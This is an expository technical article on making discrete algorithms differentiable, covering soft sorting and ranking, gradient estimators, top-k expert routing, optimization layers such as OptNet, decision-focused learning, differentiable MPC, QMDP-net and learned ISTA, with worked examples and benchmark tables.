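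Blondel and colleagues avoided the matrix. The six possible orderings of the ranks 1, 2 and 3 are the corners of a flat hexagon in three-dimensional space, and the corresponding shape for n items is called the permutahedron. Their soft ranks are the point of this shape nearest to −s/ε, where ε acts as the temperature. After an ordinary sort, a classical algorithm finds that point in a single pass, so the running time grows only as n log n. In the example, the soft ranks are 1.47, 1.57 and 2.97 at ε = 1, but below ε = 0.1 they are exactly 1, 2 and 3 and the gradient is zero. The soft ranks never reverse the order of the scores. The companion method for sorted values can badly distort values that are far apart. At ε = 1, it turns 10 and 0 into 5.5 and 4.5. *Metric-agnostic Learning-to-Rank via Boosting and Rank Approximation* (2026) still builds its loss on the soft ranks and argues that they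 suit large ranking problems better than the alternatives.

Another route starts from sorting networks, which despite the name are not neural networks. A sorting network compares fixed pairs of positions in a fixed sequence and swaps each pair that is in the wrong order. Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Sorting Networks for Scalable Sorting and Ranking Supervision*, softened the swap, so that the smaller output becomes

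softmin(a, b) = a·σ(β(b − a)) + b·σ(β(a − b))

where β is one divided by the temperature. The simplest network needs n layers of swaps, while the bitonic design needs only 55 layers for 1,024 items. Computing the full soft matrix with the bitonic design costs about n²(log n)² operations, and its rows and columns all add up to one. Over many layers, nearly equal values blend into each other and very different values pass back almost no gradient. Petersen and colleagues reduced both problems by replacing each difference x inside the curve with x/|x|^λ, where λ lies between 0 and 1, which moves small and large differences towards ±1.

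The softened swap can also produce gradients with the wrong sign. At β = 1, the soft minimum of 2 and 0 is 0.24, but that of 5 and 0 is 0.03, so raising an input lowers the output. Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues proved in *Monotonic Differentiable Sorting Networks* (2022) that preventing this requires a curve whose slope falls off no faster than 1/x². With the curve arctan(x)/π + ½, the two soft minimums are 0.30 and 0.31, and the output never falls when an input rises, a property called monotonicity. NeuralSort and Sinkhorn sorting lack it even for two items.

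| Method | Time for n items | What the soft result keeps | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ranks | n² | order of the scores | yes, for an item's own rank |
| NeuralSort | n² | valid order from the row maxima | no |
| Sinkhorn | T·n² | rows and columns add up to one | no |
| Permutahedron | n log n | order of the scores | yes, in a two-item test |
| Bitonic sorting network | n²(log n)² | rows and columns add up to one | only with a suitable curve |

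Actual speed also depends on the hardware and on whether the user needs the matrix. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) implements most of these methods in one library and reports their speed when sorting 4,096 numbers on a graphics card. The sorting network took 1.0 millisecond, about four times as long as an ordinary sort, and NeuralSort took 37 milliseconds. The permutahedron method used the least memory. In the 2021 measurements by Petersen and colleagues, which included the full matrix, NeuralSort was faster than the bitonic network at 1,024 items.

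### Learning numbers from their order

Grover and colleagues also created the standard benchmark. Each image joins four handwritten digits into a number such as 1810. A network takes one image at a time and returns a score, a soft sort orders the scores of n images, and the loss compares the result with the correct order. The network never receives the numbers themselves. The table gives the percentage of test sets in which the whole order was correct.

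| Method | 3 images | 5 images | 9 images | 15 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSort, original paper | 93.0 | 83.7 | 64.9 | 38.6 |
| NeuralSort, later rerun | 91.9 | 77.7 | 43.4 | 9.7 |
| Sinkhorn | 92.8 | 81.1 | 49.7 | 12.6 |
| Permutahedron | 90.6 | 71.5 | 29.0 | 2.8 |
| Sorting network, plain | 92.0 | 77.2 | 37.2 | 4.7 |
| Sorting network, rescaled differences | 94.3 | 83.4 | 56.3 | 23.5 |
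| Sorting network, monotonic | 94.6 | 85.0 | 62.2 | 31.8 |

The built-in sort helps. A network that predicted the places without a sorting step got 9.3 percent of the five-image sets right. Fifteen images have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, so even the low scores in the last column are far above chance.

The ranking of the methods is less certain. *SoftSort* (2020), which introduces a simpler relative of NeuralSort, attributes NeuralSort's poor rerun to an unsuitable learning rate and temperature. With better settings, NeuralSort beat Sinkhorn sorting on sets of 9 and 15 images. Training time also affects the results. The sorting network with rescaled differences reached 35.4 percent on 15 images in the 2021 paper, which allowed up to a million training steps, but 23.5 percent in the 2022 comparison, which allowed 200,000. The evidence that monotonicity helps is stronger, because Petersen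 and colleagues compared the curves under the same conditions. On photographs of house numbers, the monotonic versions ordered about 13 percent of the 15-image sets correctly, while the best earlier sorting network ordered 2.4 percent correctly.

A network can order numbers perfectly without learning their values, because returning twice each number, or its logarithm, would give the same order. The size of its scores therefore has no intended meaning unless the designer adds examples with known values.

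In another experiment, Grover and colleagues trained a network to supply features for a nearest-neighbour classifier, a classical method that labels an image from the most similar labelled images. On a standard set of small colour photographs, the classifier reached 44.2 percent accuracy with the best separately learned features and 90.7 percent with joint training. A plain network of nearly the same design, without the nearest-neighbour step, did better still, at 95.1 percent.

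### Random choices and substitute gradients

The average outcome of a random choice is smooth, even though each outcome is discrete. Suppose a program picks one of the three items, whose scores are 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5, with softmax probabilities of 47, 43 and 10 percent. If the first item causes a loss of 1 and the others cause none, the average loss is 0.47, and its gradient with respect to the first score is 0.47 × 0.53 ≈ 0.25.

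The policy gradient, also known as REINFORCE, estimates this from sampled choices by multiplying the loss by the gradient of the logarithm of the choice's probability. In the example, each draw gives either 0.53 or 0. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average, but single draws vary widely around 0.25. This variance usually makes the plain method impractical for large problems.

Gumbel-softmax gives gradients that scatter less but are somewhat biased. It adds a random number gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ) to each score sᵢ, with uᵢ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Picking the largest sum selects each item with exactly its softmax probability. The method replaces this pick with softmax((s + g)/τ), which has a gradient. At low temperatures τ, the soft pick is close to the real one, but the gradients scatter more. Gumbel-softmax treats every possible outcome as a separate item, so it can't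 handle the trillion orders of 15 images. Grover and colleagues instead added the noise to the scores and passed them through NeuralSort. On sets of 15 images this gave 41.8 percent, slightly more than without noise.

A designer who needs a real choice during training can use a straight-through gradient. The program makes the hard choice on the way forward and uses the gradient of a soft version on the way back. Paulus and colleagues write this as

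f_ST(x) = stop(f(x)) + f_τ(x) − stop(f_τ(x))

where f is the hard function, f_τ is its soft version, and "stop" tells the software to treat a term as a constant. The two soft terms cancel in the value but not in the gradient. The result is biased, because the gradient belongs to a function that the program did not run. There is also a trap when a program multiplies two such functions. The product rule multiplies each soft gradient by the other function's hard value, so if both hard values are zero, the gradient vanishes after all. The remedy is to apply the trick once, to the whole product.

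Perturbed optimizers extend the idea of random noise to whole algorithms. They run the unmodified algorithm y on several noisy copies of its input and average the answers. If Z is standard normal noise and ε its strength, the gradient of the average answer is

(1/ε) · E[ y(s + εZ) Zᵀ ]

where E stands for the average over the noise. An estimate from random samples is unbiased for the noise-averaged algorithm, though not for the original one. Weak noise keeps the average close to the original, but dividing by a small ε magnifies the sampling error. Every sample also costs another run.

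### Shortest paths on map images

Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, needed only one extra run. Their method works for solvers that minimize a total of separate costs, such as the length of a route. Let w be the costs, y(w) the solver's answer and g the gradient of the loss with respect to that answer. The backward step calls the solver again with the costs w + λg and returns

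−(1/λ) · [ y(w) − y(w + λg) ]

Suppose route A costs 2.0 and route B costs 2.5, so the solver picks A, but B is correct. Counting wrong choices as the loss gives g = (1, −1). With λ = 0.1, the changed costs are 2.1 and 2.4, the solver still picks A, and the gradient is zero. With λ = 1, they are 3.0 and 1.5, the solver switches to B, and the gradient is (−1, 1). Gradient descent then raises the cost of A and lowers that of B. The method uses no random sampling and gives the exact gradient of a function that replaces the original function's jumps with slopes. A larger λ widens the slopes but makes the function differ more from the original. The paper's experiments used values of about 10 to 20.

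In the main test, a network took a terrain map from the computer game Warcraft II and predicted a weight for each square, representing how hard it was to cross. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, then found the route between opposite corners with the lowest total weight. The training data were 10,000 maps with their best routes, but without the weights. On new maps, 96.0 percent of the predicted routes had the lowest possible total weight at 12 × 12 squares, and 94.0 percent did at 30 × 30. A standard image network without a solver reached 23.0 percent on the small maps and zero on the large ones, although it had fitted nearly all the training examples. Vlastelica and colleagues included this network only as a sanity check, so the comparison shows how much a solver helps, but not how this gradient performs against others.

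The solver runs unchanged in training and in use. For any costs the network predicts, it returns a connected route with the lowest total cost. The costs are only partly identifiable, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change which routes are best.

A second experiment tested the intermediate values more directly. The network received images of national flags, placed each country's capital on a globe, and passed the distances to a solver for the shortest round trip. Its only training targets were the correct trips. On new combinations of 40 flags, 96.7 percent of its trips were correct. The authors plotted ten of the learned locations, in Southeast Asia and Australia, and these matched the real ones after the globe was rotated. Many overlapping trips through the same 100 capitals evidently constrain the locations tightly.

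### Top-k selection and expert routing

Discrete choice is now part of many large language models. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called the router scores subnetworks called experts for each piece of text, and only the k highest-scoring experts run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 24 such layers, each with 32 experts, and runs four experts per layer, according to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026). Each layer adds up the outputs of the chosen experts, weighted by a softmax over their scores.

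This design, which *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) calls the most prevalent, mostly does without a gradient for the selection step instead of substituting one. Gradients reach the router through the weights of the chosen experts, and the choice is treated as fixed. With the scores 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5 and k = 2, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48, and the third expert's score gets no gradient, even if that expert would have given the best answer. With k = 1 the only weight is always 1, so the router gets no gradient from the loss. *ProbMoE* (2026) warns that training then explores few alternatives, which can entrench the use of a few experts. The straight-through alternative, as *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes it, sends gradients to all experts' scores as if there were no selection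 step.

Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, treat the choice as random and combine two gradients. For a sampled set I of k items, with loss L, the router's gradient is

λ(L − b)·∇log π(I) + ∇L

where π(I) is the probability of choosing that set and b is the average loss on the other examples in the batch. The first term is a policy gradient and teaches the router which items to choose. The second is the usual gradient and teaches it how to weight the chosen ones. At λ = 1 the sum is unbiased but noisy, and at λ = 0 it is steadier but biased, because it ignores the choice. The best results came from values in between. On an artificial regression task, the method picked the right item over 20 percent more accurately than methods that drop or approximate the first term.

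Other researchers smooth the selection itself. LapSum, a 2025 method, gives each item a weight between 0 and 1,

pᵢ = F((rᵢ − b)/t)

where r stands for the scores, t for the temperature and F for an S-shaped curve, the cumulative Laplace distribution. It sets the threshold b so that the weights add up to exactly k. This amounts to a perturbed selection without sampling error, since pᵢ is the exact probability that score i plus Laplace noise exceeds b. For the three example scores with k = 2 and t = 1, the weights are 0.84, 0.82 and 0.34. *Differentiable Fast Top-K Selection for Large-Scale Recommendation* (2025) presents a faster method that simply puts the threshold halfway between the last accepted and the first rejected score. With LapSum's curve, that threshold would give a total of 1.78 instead of 2.

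*Fast LapSum* (Antczak, Książek and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the speed penalty for an exact total. The program estimates the threshold from a random sample, sorts only the scores near that estimate and checks that the threshold lies in that range. If repeated attempts fail, it sorts all the scores. It processes a hundred million scores in 7 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 5.2 seconds for the original LapSum. NeuralSort's matrix no longer fits in memory at 100,000 scores.

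Even when the total is exact, more than k items can be active. *SoftMoE* (2026) uses LapSum for expert routing, and in the example the third expert would contribute 17 percent of the total weight. If the finished model runs only the top two, that contribution disappears, and the later layers receive inputs unlike those in training. Running every expert avoids this mismatch, but gpt-oss-20b would then have to run 32 experts per layer instead of four. Gong and colleagues reject most soft selection methods for this reason.

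The effect of switching from soft to hard operations depends on how the result is used. Blondel and colleagues trained models to predict rankings with soft ranks in the loss and used ordinary ranks afterwards, which could not change any predicted order because their soft ranks preserve it. The soft layer improved results on 15 of 21 datasets and worsened them on two. Antczak and colleagues had to handle the switch more carefully. They thinned out a three-dimensional scene of millions of coloured blobs by first learning soft scores and then keeping a fixed number of blobs, as few as 30 percent, with almost no visible loss. When searching for the few pixels whose change would fool an image classifier, they made the hard selection at every training step and used LapSum only for the gradient, so the number of changed pixels stayed within the limit throughout training.

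## Optimization problems as network layers

A shortest-path solver picks one route or another, so its answer jumps as its inputs change, and the designer has to supply a substitute gradient. The solutions of many other optimization problems change gradually with their inputs. For example, a power company's cheapest production plan usually changes a little when the demand forecast changes a little. These problems have an exact gradient, and a network can contain the whole problem as a layer. The layer's inputs set the numbers in the problem, and its output is the solution.

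Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, built such layers from quadratic programs, which have the form

minimize ½zᵀQz + qᵀz subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h

Here z is the list of unknowns. Q and q define the objective, A and b define the equations that z must satisfy, and G and h define the limits it must stay within. The designer can fix any of these six quantities, train it, or let an earlier layer compute it.

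### Differentiating the optimality conditions

The gradient of such a layer follows from the conditions that the finished solution satisfies, which are called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. They assign each constraint an extra number, a multiplier, which measures how hard the constraint pushes the solution away from where the objective alone would put it. With multipliers ν for the equations and λ for the limits, the conditions are:

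- Qz + q + Aᵀν + Gᵀλ = 0, so the objective and the constraints balance.
- Az = b and Gz ≤ h, so z satisfies the constraints.
- λᵢ ≥ 0 and λᵢ(Gz − h)ᵢ = 0 for every limit i, so a limit pushes only if the solution touches it.

The problem "minimize ½(x − θ)² subject to x at most 1" shows how this works. The solution is the allowed number closest to θ, which is min(θ, 1). The KKT conditions are x − θ + λ = 0 and λ(x − 1) = 0, with x ≤ 1 and λ ≥ 0. If θ changes by a small amount dθ, then x and λ change by amounts dx and dλ that keep both equations true:

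dx + dλ = dθ

λ·dx + (x − 1)·dλ = 0

At θ = 0.4, the solution is x = 0.4 and λ = 0. The second equation becomes −0.6·dλ = 0, so dλ = 0, dx = dθ, and the gradient is 1. At θ = 1.5, the solution is x = 1 and λ = 0.5. The second equation becomes 0.5·dx = 0, so dx = 0 and the gradient is 0. At θ = 1, the solution has a kink. Both λ and x − 1 are zero, so the second equation becomes 0 = 0 and dx is undetermined.

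The zero gradient can stall training. If the network outputs θ = 1.5 and the right answer is 0.8, the layer returns 1 and passes back no signal to lower θ.

For a full quadratic program, the same step gives a system of linear equations with one unknown for each variable and each constraint. OptNet's solver does most of the computation for this system while solving the program, so the backward pass adds almost no computation. Amos and Kolter proved that the gradient exists for all but a vanishingly small set of inputs if Q is positive definite (the objective curves upwards in every direction) and none of the equality constraints is redundant.

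The forward pass takes a lot of computation, and the amount grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at about 1,000 variables. Their solver handled 128 problems at once, each with 100 variables and 100 constraints, in 0.18 seconds on a graphics card. Gurobi, a commercial solver running on an ordinary processor, took 4.7 seconds.

Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*, extended the method to convex problems in general, in which any solution that is best among its neighbours is best overall. Their software, cvxpylayers, lets the user write the problem almost as a textbook would. It then translates the problem into a standard form called a cone program:

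minimize cᵀx subject to b − Ax ∈ K

where K is a convex cone, such as the set of all vectors without negative entries. The gradient passes through three steps: from the user's parameters to A, b and c, from these to the cone program's solution, and from there to the original unknowns. The first and last steps only add up fixed multiples of their inputs, so their derivatives are fixed matrices. The middle step uses the optimality conditions and works with any cone solver. On a sparse quadratic program, one whose matrices contain mostly zeros, cvxpylayers was about five times as fast as OptNet's solver, and on a dense one the two were comparable.

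The method assumes that the problem has exactly one solution. Where the derivative doesn't exist, the software returns a least-squares substitute. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) note in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* that OptNet's linear system can become ill-conditioned, so that small rounding errors grow into large errors in the gradient. They also note that converting problems to cone programs slows cvxpylayers down on large sparse problems.

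### What the constraints guarantee

Whenever the solver succeeds, its answer satisfies the constraints as written, up to rounding. In the small example, x never exceeds 1, whatever θ the network produces. The layer solves the problem again for every new input, so its answer can violate the constraints only if that problem has no solution or the solver fails. *CG4AI* (2026) nonetheless says that OptNet doesn't enforce feasibility for unseen inputs, and lists this as a weakness.

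The guarantee is less useful if training also sets the constraints, because the output satisfies whatever equations the layer has learned, including any wrong ones. Amos and Kolter tested learned constraints on 4 × 4 Sudoku. They gave the layer 9,000 puzzles with solutions but no rules, and trained it to learn the matrix A. The layer learned most of the rules within three passes through the data and did much better on new puzzles than a conventional network, which had overfitted the training puzzles. The entries of A are not identifiable, however, because multiplying both sides of an equation by a nonzero constant leaves the solution unchanged. Amos and Kolter say that this makes the layers harder to train.

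Another experiment compared learned structure with structure supplied by people. The task was to remove noise from signals made of flat segments. Total variation denoising, a classical method, penalizes differences between neighbouring values, as defined by a matrix.

| Method | Error on new signals |
|---|---|
| Classical method, best penalty weight | 16.5 |
| Conventional network | 29.8 |
| OptNet, matrix learned from a random start | 53.3 |
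| OptNet, matrix trained from the classical one | 14.4 |

The matrix learned from scratch gave the worst results, even though it looked much like the classical one, with mostly zeros and a few neighbouring entries of opposite sign. Joint training was useful here for refining a good design, and being able to interpret a learned parameter did not mean that it worked well.

Training can also leave the optimization problem without a solution. If it moves a lower limit to 3 and the matching upper limit to 2, no number satisfies both. For constraints of the form Gz ≤ h, the designer can prevent this by choosing a point z₀ and setting h = Gz₀ + s, with s always positive. If there are no other constraints, z₀ satisfies the problem's constraints whatever values training gives G and s.

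With a linear objective, the solution jumps as the coefficients change, just as a shortest route does. Minimizing θx for x between 0 and 1 gives x = 1 when θ is negative and x = 0 when θ is positive. Adding ½εx² to the objective, with ε positive, changes the solution to −θ/ε wherever that value lies between 0 and 1. This restores a gradient in that range but changes the answer. With ε = 1 and θ = −0.3, for example, the layer returns 0.3 instead of 1.

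Finally, a plan can satisfy the predicted constraints but violate the real ones. If a network predicts that a truck can carry 10 tonnes and the real limit is 8, a plan to load 9 tonnes will look feasible but overload the truck. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) therefore requires the problem to include a correction rule and measures a plan's cost after the correction.

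### Hard limits and safety filters

The usual way to keep a network's output within a limit is to penalize violations during training. *SLP-ProbHard* (2026) notes that this cannot in general guarantee zero violations, and that the designer must choose the penalty's weight. A projection layer instead replaces the network's output with the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. The example with θ and the limit 1 is a one-dimensional projection.

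Other layers enforce limits with less computation or handle harder constraints. The descriptions of the first three methods in this table come from CG4AI, and the description of LOOP-LC comes from *DiffSlack* (2026).

| Method | How it enforces the constraints | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| HardNet | projects each output onto the allowed set | extra computation for every output |
| DC3 | solves the equations for some outputs, then reduces violations by gradient steps | no general guarantee |
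| POLICE | rewrites the network so that linear constraints hold throughout a region of inputs | one convex region only |
| LOOP-LC | maps a simple bounded shape onto the allowed set | linear constraints, and needs a known interior point |

*HardNet++* (2026) extends the approach to curved constraints. It corrects the output repeatedly, and the corrections provably converge to the allowed set under standard regularity conditions, although stopping early can leave a small violation. In one test, a learned controller steered around an elliptical obstacle and stayed close to the path of an optimal controller. Constraints that involve whole numbers or either-or choices remain difficult. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) notes that the solutions to problems with such constraints typically have no usable gradient, and that recent methods for making discrete optimization differentiable cannot guarantee that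 the constraints hold exactly.

In control, a projection can serve as a safety filter between a network and a machine. BarrierNet, which DiffSlack also describes, puts a control barrier function into a quadratic program. This function limits how fast the system may approach danger. Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and the filter limits its speed to αd, with α = 1 per second. If the network outputs a speed of 6 metres per second when the car is 4 metres away, the filter reduces it to 4. The limit shrinks as the car gets closer, so the car slows down and never reaches the wall.

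This guarantee depends on the model of the car and its surroundings. If the controller updates the speed every Δt seconds, the car is safe only while αΔt is at most 1, so if α is trained, the guarantee holds only if α stays within that limit. The filter can also fail if a measurement is wrong. If the sensor overstates the distance by a metre, the filter still allows a speed of 1 metre per second when the car touches the wall. BarrierNet also requires the control to enter the dynamics linearly, because otherwise the problem is no longer a quadratic program.

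### Forecasts trained for decisions

Constraints restrict the output, but they don't ensure that the layer's inputs mean what their names say. Suppose a company must produce one unit of power from two generators. If they produce z₁ and z₂, the total cost is

½z₁² + ½z₂² + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂, with z₁ + z₂ = 1

where c₁ and c₂ are fuel prices that a network has to predict. The true prices are 0.2 and 0.4, so the best plan is 0.6 and 0.4, at a cost of 0.54. If the network predicts 0.3 for both, the plan is 0.5 and 0.5 and costs 0.55. If it predicts 5.2 and 5.4, the plan is perfect, although both prices are far too high.

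The extra cost caused by a wrong prediction is called regret. It is 0.01 for the first forecast and zero for the second. Decision-focused learning trains the network to reduce regret, whereas standard training reduces prediction error and, as Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, observed, ignores the optimization problem entirely. Lee and colleagues derived a formula for the regret gradient:

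∇R = P(ĉ − c)

Here ĉ stands for the predicted costs and c for the true ones. The matrix P rescales the error by the curvature of the objective and keeps only the part in directions the plan can move without breaking a constraint. In the example, P subtracts the average error from both errors. If both errors are 5, they become 0, so training never corrects them. The formula requires a strictly convex objective and doesn't hold at kinks like the one at θ = 1.

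In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) tested the approach on more than eight years of data from a power grid. A network predicted demand for the next 24 hours, and an optimization layer scheduled the generators. The scheduling loss penalized each unit of shortage 100 times as heavily as a unit of excess, and output could change by only a limited amount from hour to hour. Training on the scheduling loss reduced that loss by 38.6 percent compared with training on prediction error, but made the forecasts less accurate.

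The scheduler already accounted for the high cost of shortages, but it assumed that forecast errors follow a bell curve of constant width, which Donti and colleagues knew to be false. Training on the cost could adjust the forecasts to compensate. The predicted demand would then partly correct for the scheduler's false assumption, so it would no longer be simply the best estimate of demand.

The built-in optimization was still valuable because it enforced the limit on hourly changes for every forecast, which a network that produced schedules directly could not learn to do well enough. On a similar scheduling task, *End-to-End Stochastic Optimization with Energy-Based Model* (2022) reports that such a network had two to three times the cost of a forecaster trained separately from the scheduler.

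The gains depend on how wrong the forecasting model is. When Donti and colleagues generated artificial demand from a linear model, a linear forecaster trained in the ordinary way gave the best decisions. When the true model was nonlinear, the same kind of forecaster did very poorly, and training it on the cost of the resulting decisions helped a lot. In a battery-trading test, training on the cost gave better average results in all four settings, but the differences were not statistically significant.

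Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, explains this pattern with a choice between two routes, one with a fixed cost and one whose cost depends on a condition x. The better route changes near x = 1. A least-squares fit follows the data closely overall but puts the switch at x = 4, while a looser fit puts it near 1. A model that can't be accurate everywhere should therefore be accurate where the decision changes. Liu adds that if the model can represent the true costs, training on decisions can need more data than training on costs, because decisions give less information about the costs.

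*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) analyses a deployed system that allocates limited resources in a maternal and child health programme. Its data show that better overall prediction accuracy can come with worse system performance.

### Learned dynamics in a controller

Model-predictive control (MPC) uses a model of a machine's dynamics to find the sequence of actions over the next few steps that minimizes a cost function, carries out the first action, and then plans again. Amos, Jimenez and colleagues (2018) made both the cost function and the dynamics model trainable in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*. Their solver replaces the nonlinear planning problem with a series of simpler approximations until the plan stops changing. The KKT conditions of the last approximation then give the gradient in a single extra solve. If the plan doesn't converge, which often happens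 when a neural network models the dynamics, this gradient is usually wrong.

In the first experiment, the learner was given the expert's costs but not its dynamics, and had to find dynamics that reproduced the expert's behaviour. Eight runs of gradient descent started from different random values. Four recovered the true dynamics and imitated the expert perfectly. In the other four, training got stuck and the learned dynamics moved far from the true ones.

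In the second experiment, the learner could not recover the true dynamics because its equations left out the friction and wind-like force acting on the pendulum the expert controlled. The standard practice of fitting the equations to the pendulum's observed motion gave slightly better predictions of the next state, but training through the controller gave better imitation of the expert. As in the power grid, the remaining parameters could compensate for what the model left out.

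More recent systems use the method in larger networks. *Imperative MPC* (2025) applies it to drone attitude control. In *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026), a driving network supplies the costs and targets, and an MPC layer computes the action. A solver that runs many planning problems at once on a graphics card makes this training possible, but the layer still requires more computation than a conventional one.

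### A planner that works better with a wrong model

QMDP-net, by Karkus, Hsu and Lee (2017), in *QMDP-Net*, shows most clearly how a wrong model can help. A robot has a map and a goal but doesn't know where on the map it is. One module, the filter, maintains a probability for each possible position. The second module is a classical planner called QMDP, which computes the value Q(s, a) of each action a at each position s and picks the action with the highest average,

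q(a) = Σₛ Q(s, a)·b(s)

where b(s) is the probability of position s. People fixed these calculations. Training sets the effects of actions, the reliability of observations and the rewards, using only recorded actions and observations from successful runs.

QMDP is fast because it assumes the robot will know its position and direction from the next step on. Suppose the robot can't tell which of two ways it is facing. Turning left is worth 10 in one case and 0 in the other, and turning right is the reverse. Staying put is worth 9 in both cases, because the planner assumes the robot can turn the correct way at the next step. The averages are 5, 5 and 9, so the robot stays, learns nothing and may remain stuck.

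Karkus and colleagues compared their network with QMDP running on the true model. The last column shows results for a conventional network with memory and no built-in planner. The numbers are percentages of successful runs.

| Task | QMDP, true model | QMDP-net | Conventional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 10 × 10 grid | 99.8 | 99.6 | 90.0 |
| 29 × 29 maze | 63.2 | 98.0 | 9.2 |
| Hallway2, designed to expose QMDP's weakness | 37.3 | 82.9 | 77.8 |

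Karkus and colleagues conclude that the network learned an "incorrect" but useful model. To support this, they altered the rewards in the maze task by hand, making the penalty for staying put 50 times as large and the penalty for turning right 10 times as large. When ordinary QMDP planned with these false rewards, its success rate in the unaltered maze rose from 63.2 to 93.0 percent.

The learned quantities kept part of their meaning. In a grid task, the network learned negative rewards for obstacles and a positive reward for the goal, and its position estimates were reasonable. But the filter and the planner learned different effects for the same actions, and forcing them to share the same learned effects could make the results worse.

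The network also lost a useful property of the classical planner, whose plans improve with more iterations when its model is correct and fully known. Karkus and colleagues trained the network with 90 iterations and then used it on the map of a building at MIT. It succeeded in 86.2 percent of runs with 90 iterations and 96.0 percent with 180, but only 91.4 percent with 450. They suggest that the learned model can overfit to the number of iterations used in training.

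### Better decisions as the aim

Researchers who build these systems don't regard such inaccuracies as failures. Donti and colleagues accept that a perfect forecast would also give the best decisions, but they argue that every real model makes errors and that the task should determine which ones matter. Amos, Jimenez and colleagues argue that engineers rarely want a model of the dynamics for its own sake. Karkus and colleagues say they want a good policy rather than a correct model.

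This works well as long as nobody uses the learned values for anything else. In the generator example, the predicted prices of 5.2 and 5.4 give the perfect plan when the company has to produce exactly one unit itself. If it can also buy power at a price of 1, a company following the same forecast would shut down both generators and pay 1.00 for a unit it could have produced for 0.54. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Lee and colleagues found that their method kept its advantage when they changed the constraints, though they did not test every such change.

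Designers can reduce the risk by keeping some of the ordinary prediction loss. Donti and colleagues recommend a weighted combination of the two losses for typical use. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) adds that the decision loss is flat in some places and steep in others, which makes early training unstable. Its method starts with a direction halfway between the two gradients and gradually shifts towards the gradient of the decision loss. In the generator example, even a small weight on prediction error would pull the prices back towards 0.2 and 0.4, because shifting both prices together does not change the decision loss.

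## Iterative algorithms turned into network layers

Algorithm unrolling, or unfolding, runs an iterative algorithm for a fixed number of iterations and makes each iteration a layer of a network. Numbers inside the algorithm become trainable parameters, and backpropagation runs through all the layers. The optimization layers of Amos and Kolter instead run a solver until it finds the solution, then compute the gradient from the conditions that the solution satisfies. The trained version of an unrolled algorithm usually needs far fewer iterations than the original, but the proof that the original reaches the solution no longer applies automatically. *Algorithm Unrolling* (Monga, Li and Eldar, 2019) traces the technique to a 2010 paper on sparse coding.

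### From ISTA to LISTA

Sparse coding describes a signal as a combination of a few elements from a dictionary. The signal b might be a small patch of a photograph, and the elements, which form the columns of a matrix A, might be edges in different positions and directions. The code x gives the amount of each element. A typical dictionary has more elements than the signal has entries, so many codes reproduce the signal equally well. Sparse coding picks the one that minimizes

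½‖b − Ax‖² + α‖x‖₁

The first term is the squared error. The second is α times the sum of the absolute values in x, and it favours codes with many zeros.

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts from x = 0 and repeats the update

x ← h_θ( x + (1/L)·Aᵀ(b − Ax) ), with θ = α/L

The expression inside the brackets is an ordinary gradient step on the squared error. The soft threshold h_θ then moves every entry towards zero by θ, and sets entries smaller than θ in magnitude to zero. With θ = 0.05, it turns 0.5 into 0.45 and −0.03 into 0. The convergence proof requires L to be larger than the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, which measures how sharply the squared error curves in its steepest direction. A smaller L gives longer steps, which can overshoot.

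Suppose the dictionary consists of two similar elements, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the signal is (1, 0), and α = 0.1. The best code is (0.9, 0), which uses only the first element, and the penalty reduces its amount from 1 to 0.9. The largest eigenvalue is 1.8, so L = 2 is safe. ISTA's first two iterations give (0.45, 0.35) and (0.535, 0.345). Both elements get large amounts at first because both resemble the signal. ISTA needs 21 iterations to reduce the second amount to zero.

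This was too slow for real-time image recognition. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, rewrote the update as

x ← h_θ( W₁b + W₂x )

In ISTA, W₁ is Aᵀ/L and W₂ is I − AᵀA/L, where I is the identity matrix. Gregor and LeCun fixed the number of iterations and trained W₁, W₂ and θ, which all layers shared. Each training example paired an image patch with its best code, computed by a conventional solver, and the loss was the squared distance between that code and the network's. They named the result learned ISTA, or LISTA.

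The two-element dictionary shows how training can save iterations by specializing in one kind of signal. If W₁ is the inverse of A and θ is 0.1, a single thresholding step gives the best code for every signal that is a multiple of one element. For a signal that contains both elements, each with coefficient 1, the same step returns (0.9, 0.9), while the best code is about (0.944, 0.944). A dictionary with more elements than signal entries has no inverse, so a real network needs more layers and still only approximates the best code.

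Gregor and LeCun tested LISTA on 10 × 10 pixel patches and compared it with FISTA, an accelerated version of ISTA. The table gives the squared error of the codes.

| Dictionary size | FISTA, 1 iteration | LISTA, 1 iteration | LISTA, 3 iterations | LISTA, 7 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 elements | 21 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 400 elements | 22 | 2.45 | 2.12 | 1.62 |

FISTA needed 18 iterations to match one LISTA iteration with the smaller dictionary and 35 with the larger one. A LISTA iteration can take more arithmetic than a FISTA iteration because W₂ has an entry for every pair of elements. However, removing about 80 percent of these entries raised the error only from about 1.6 to about 2.0.

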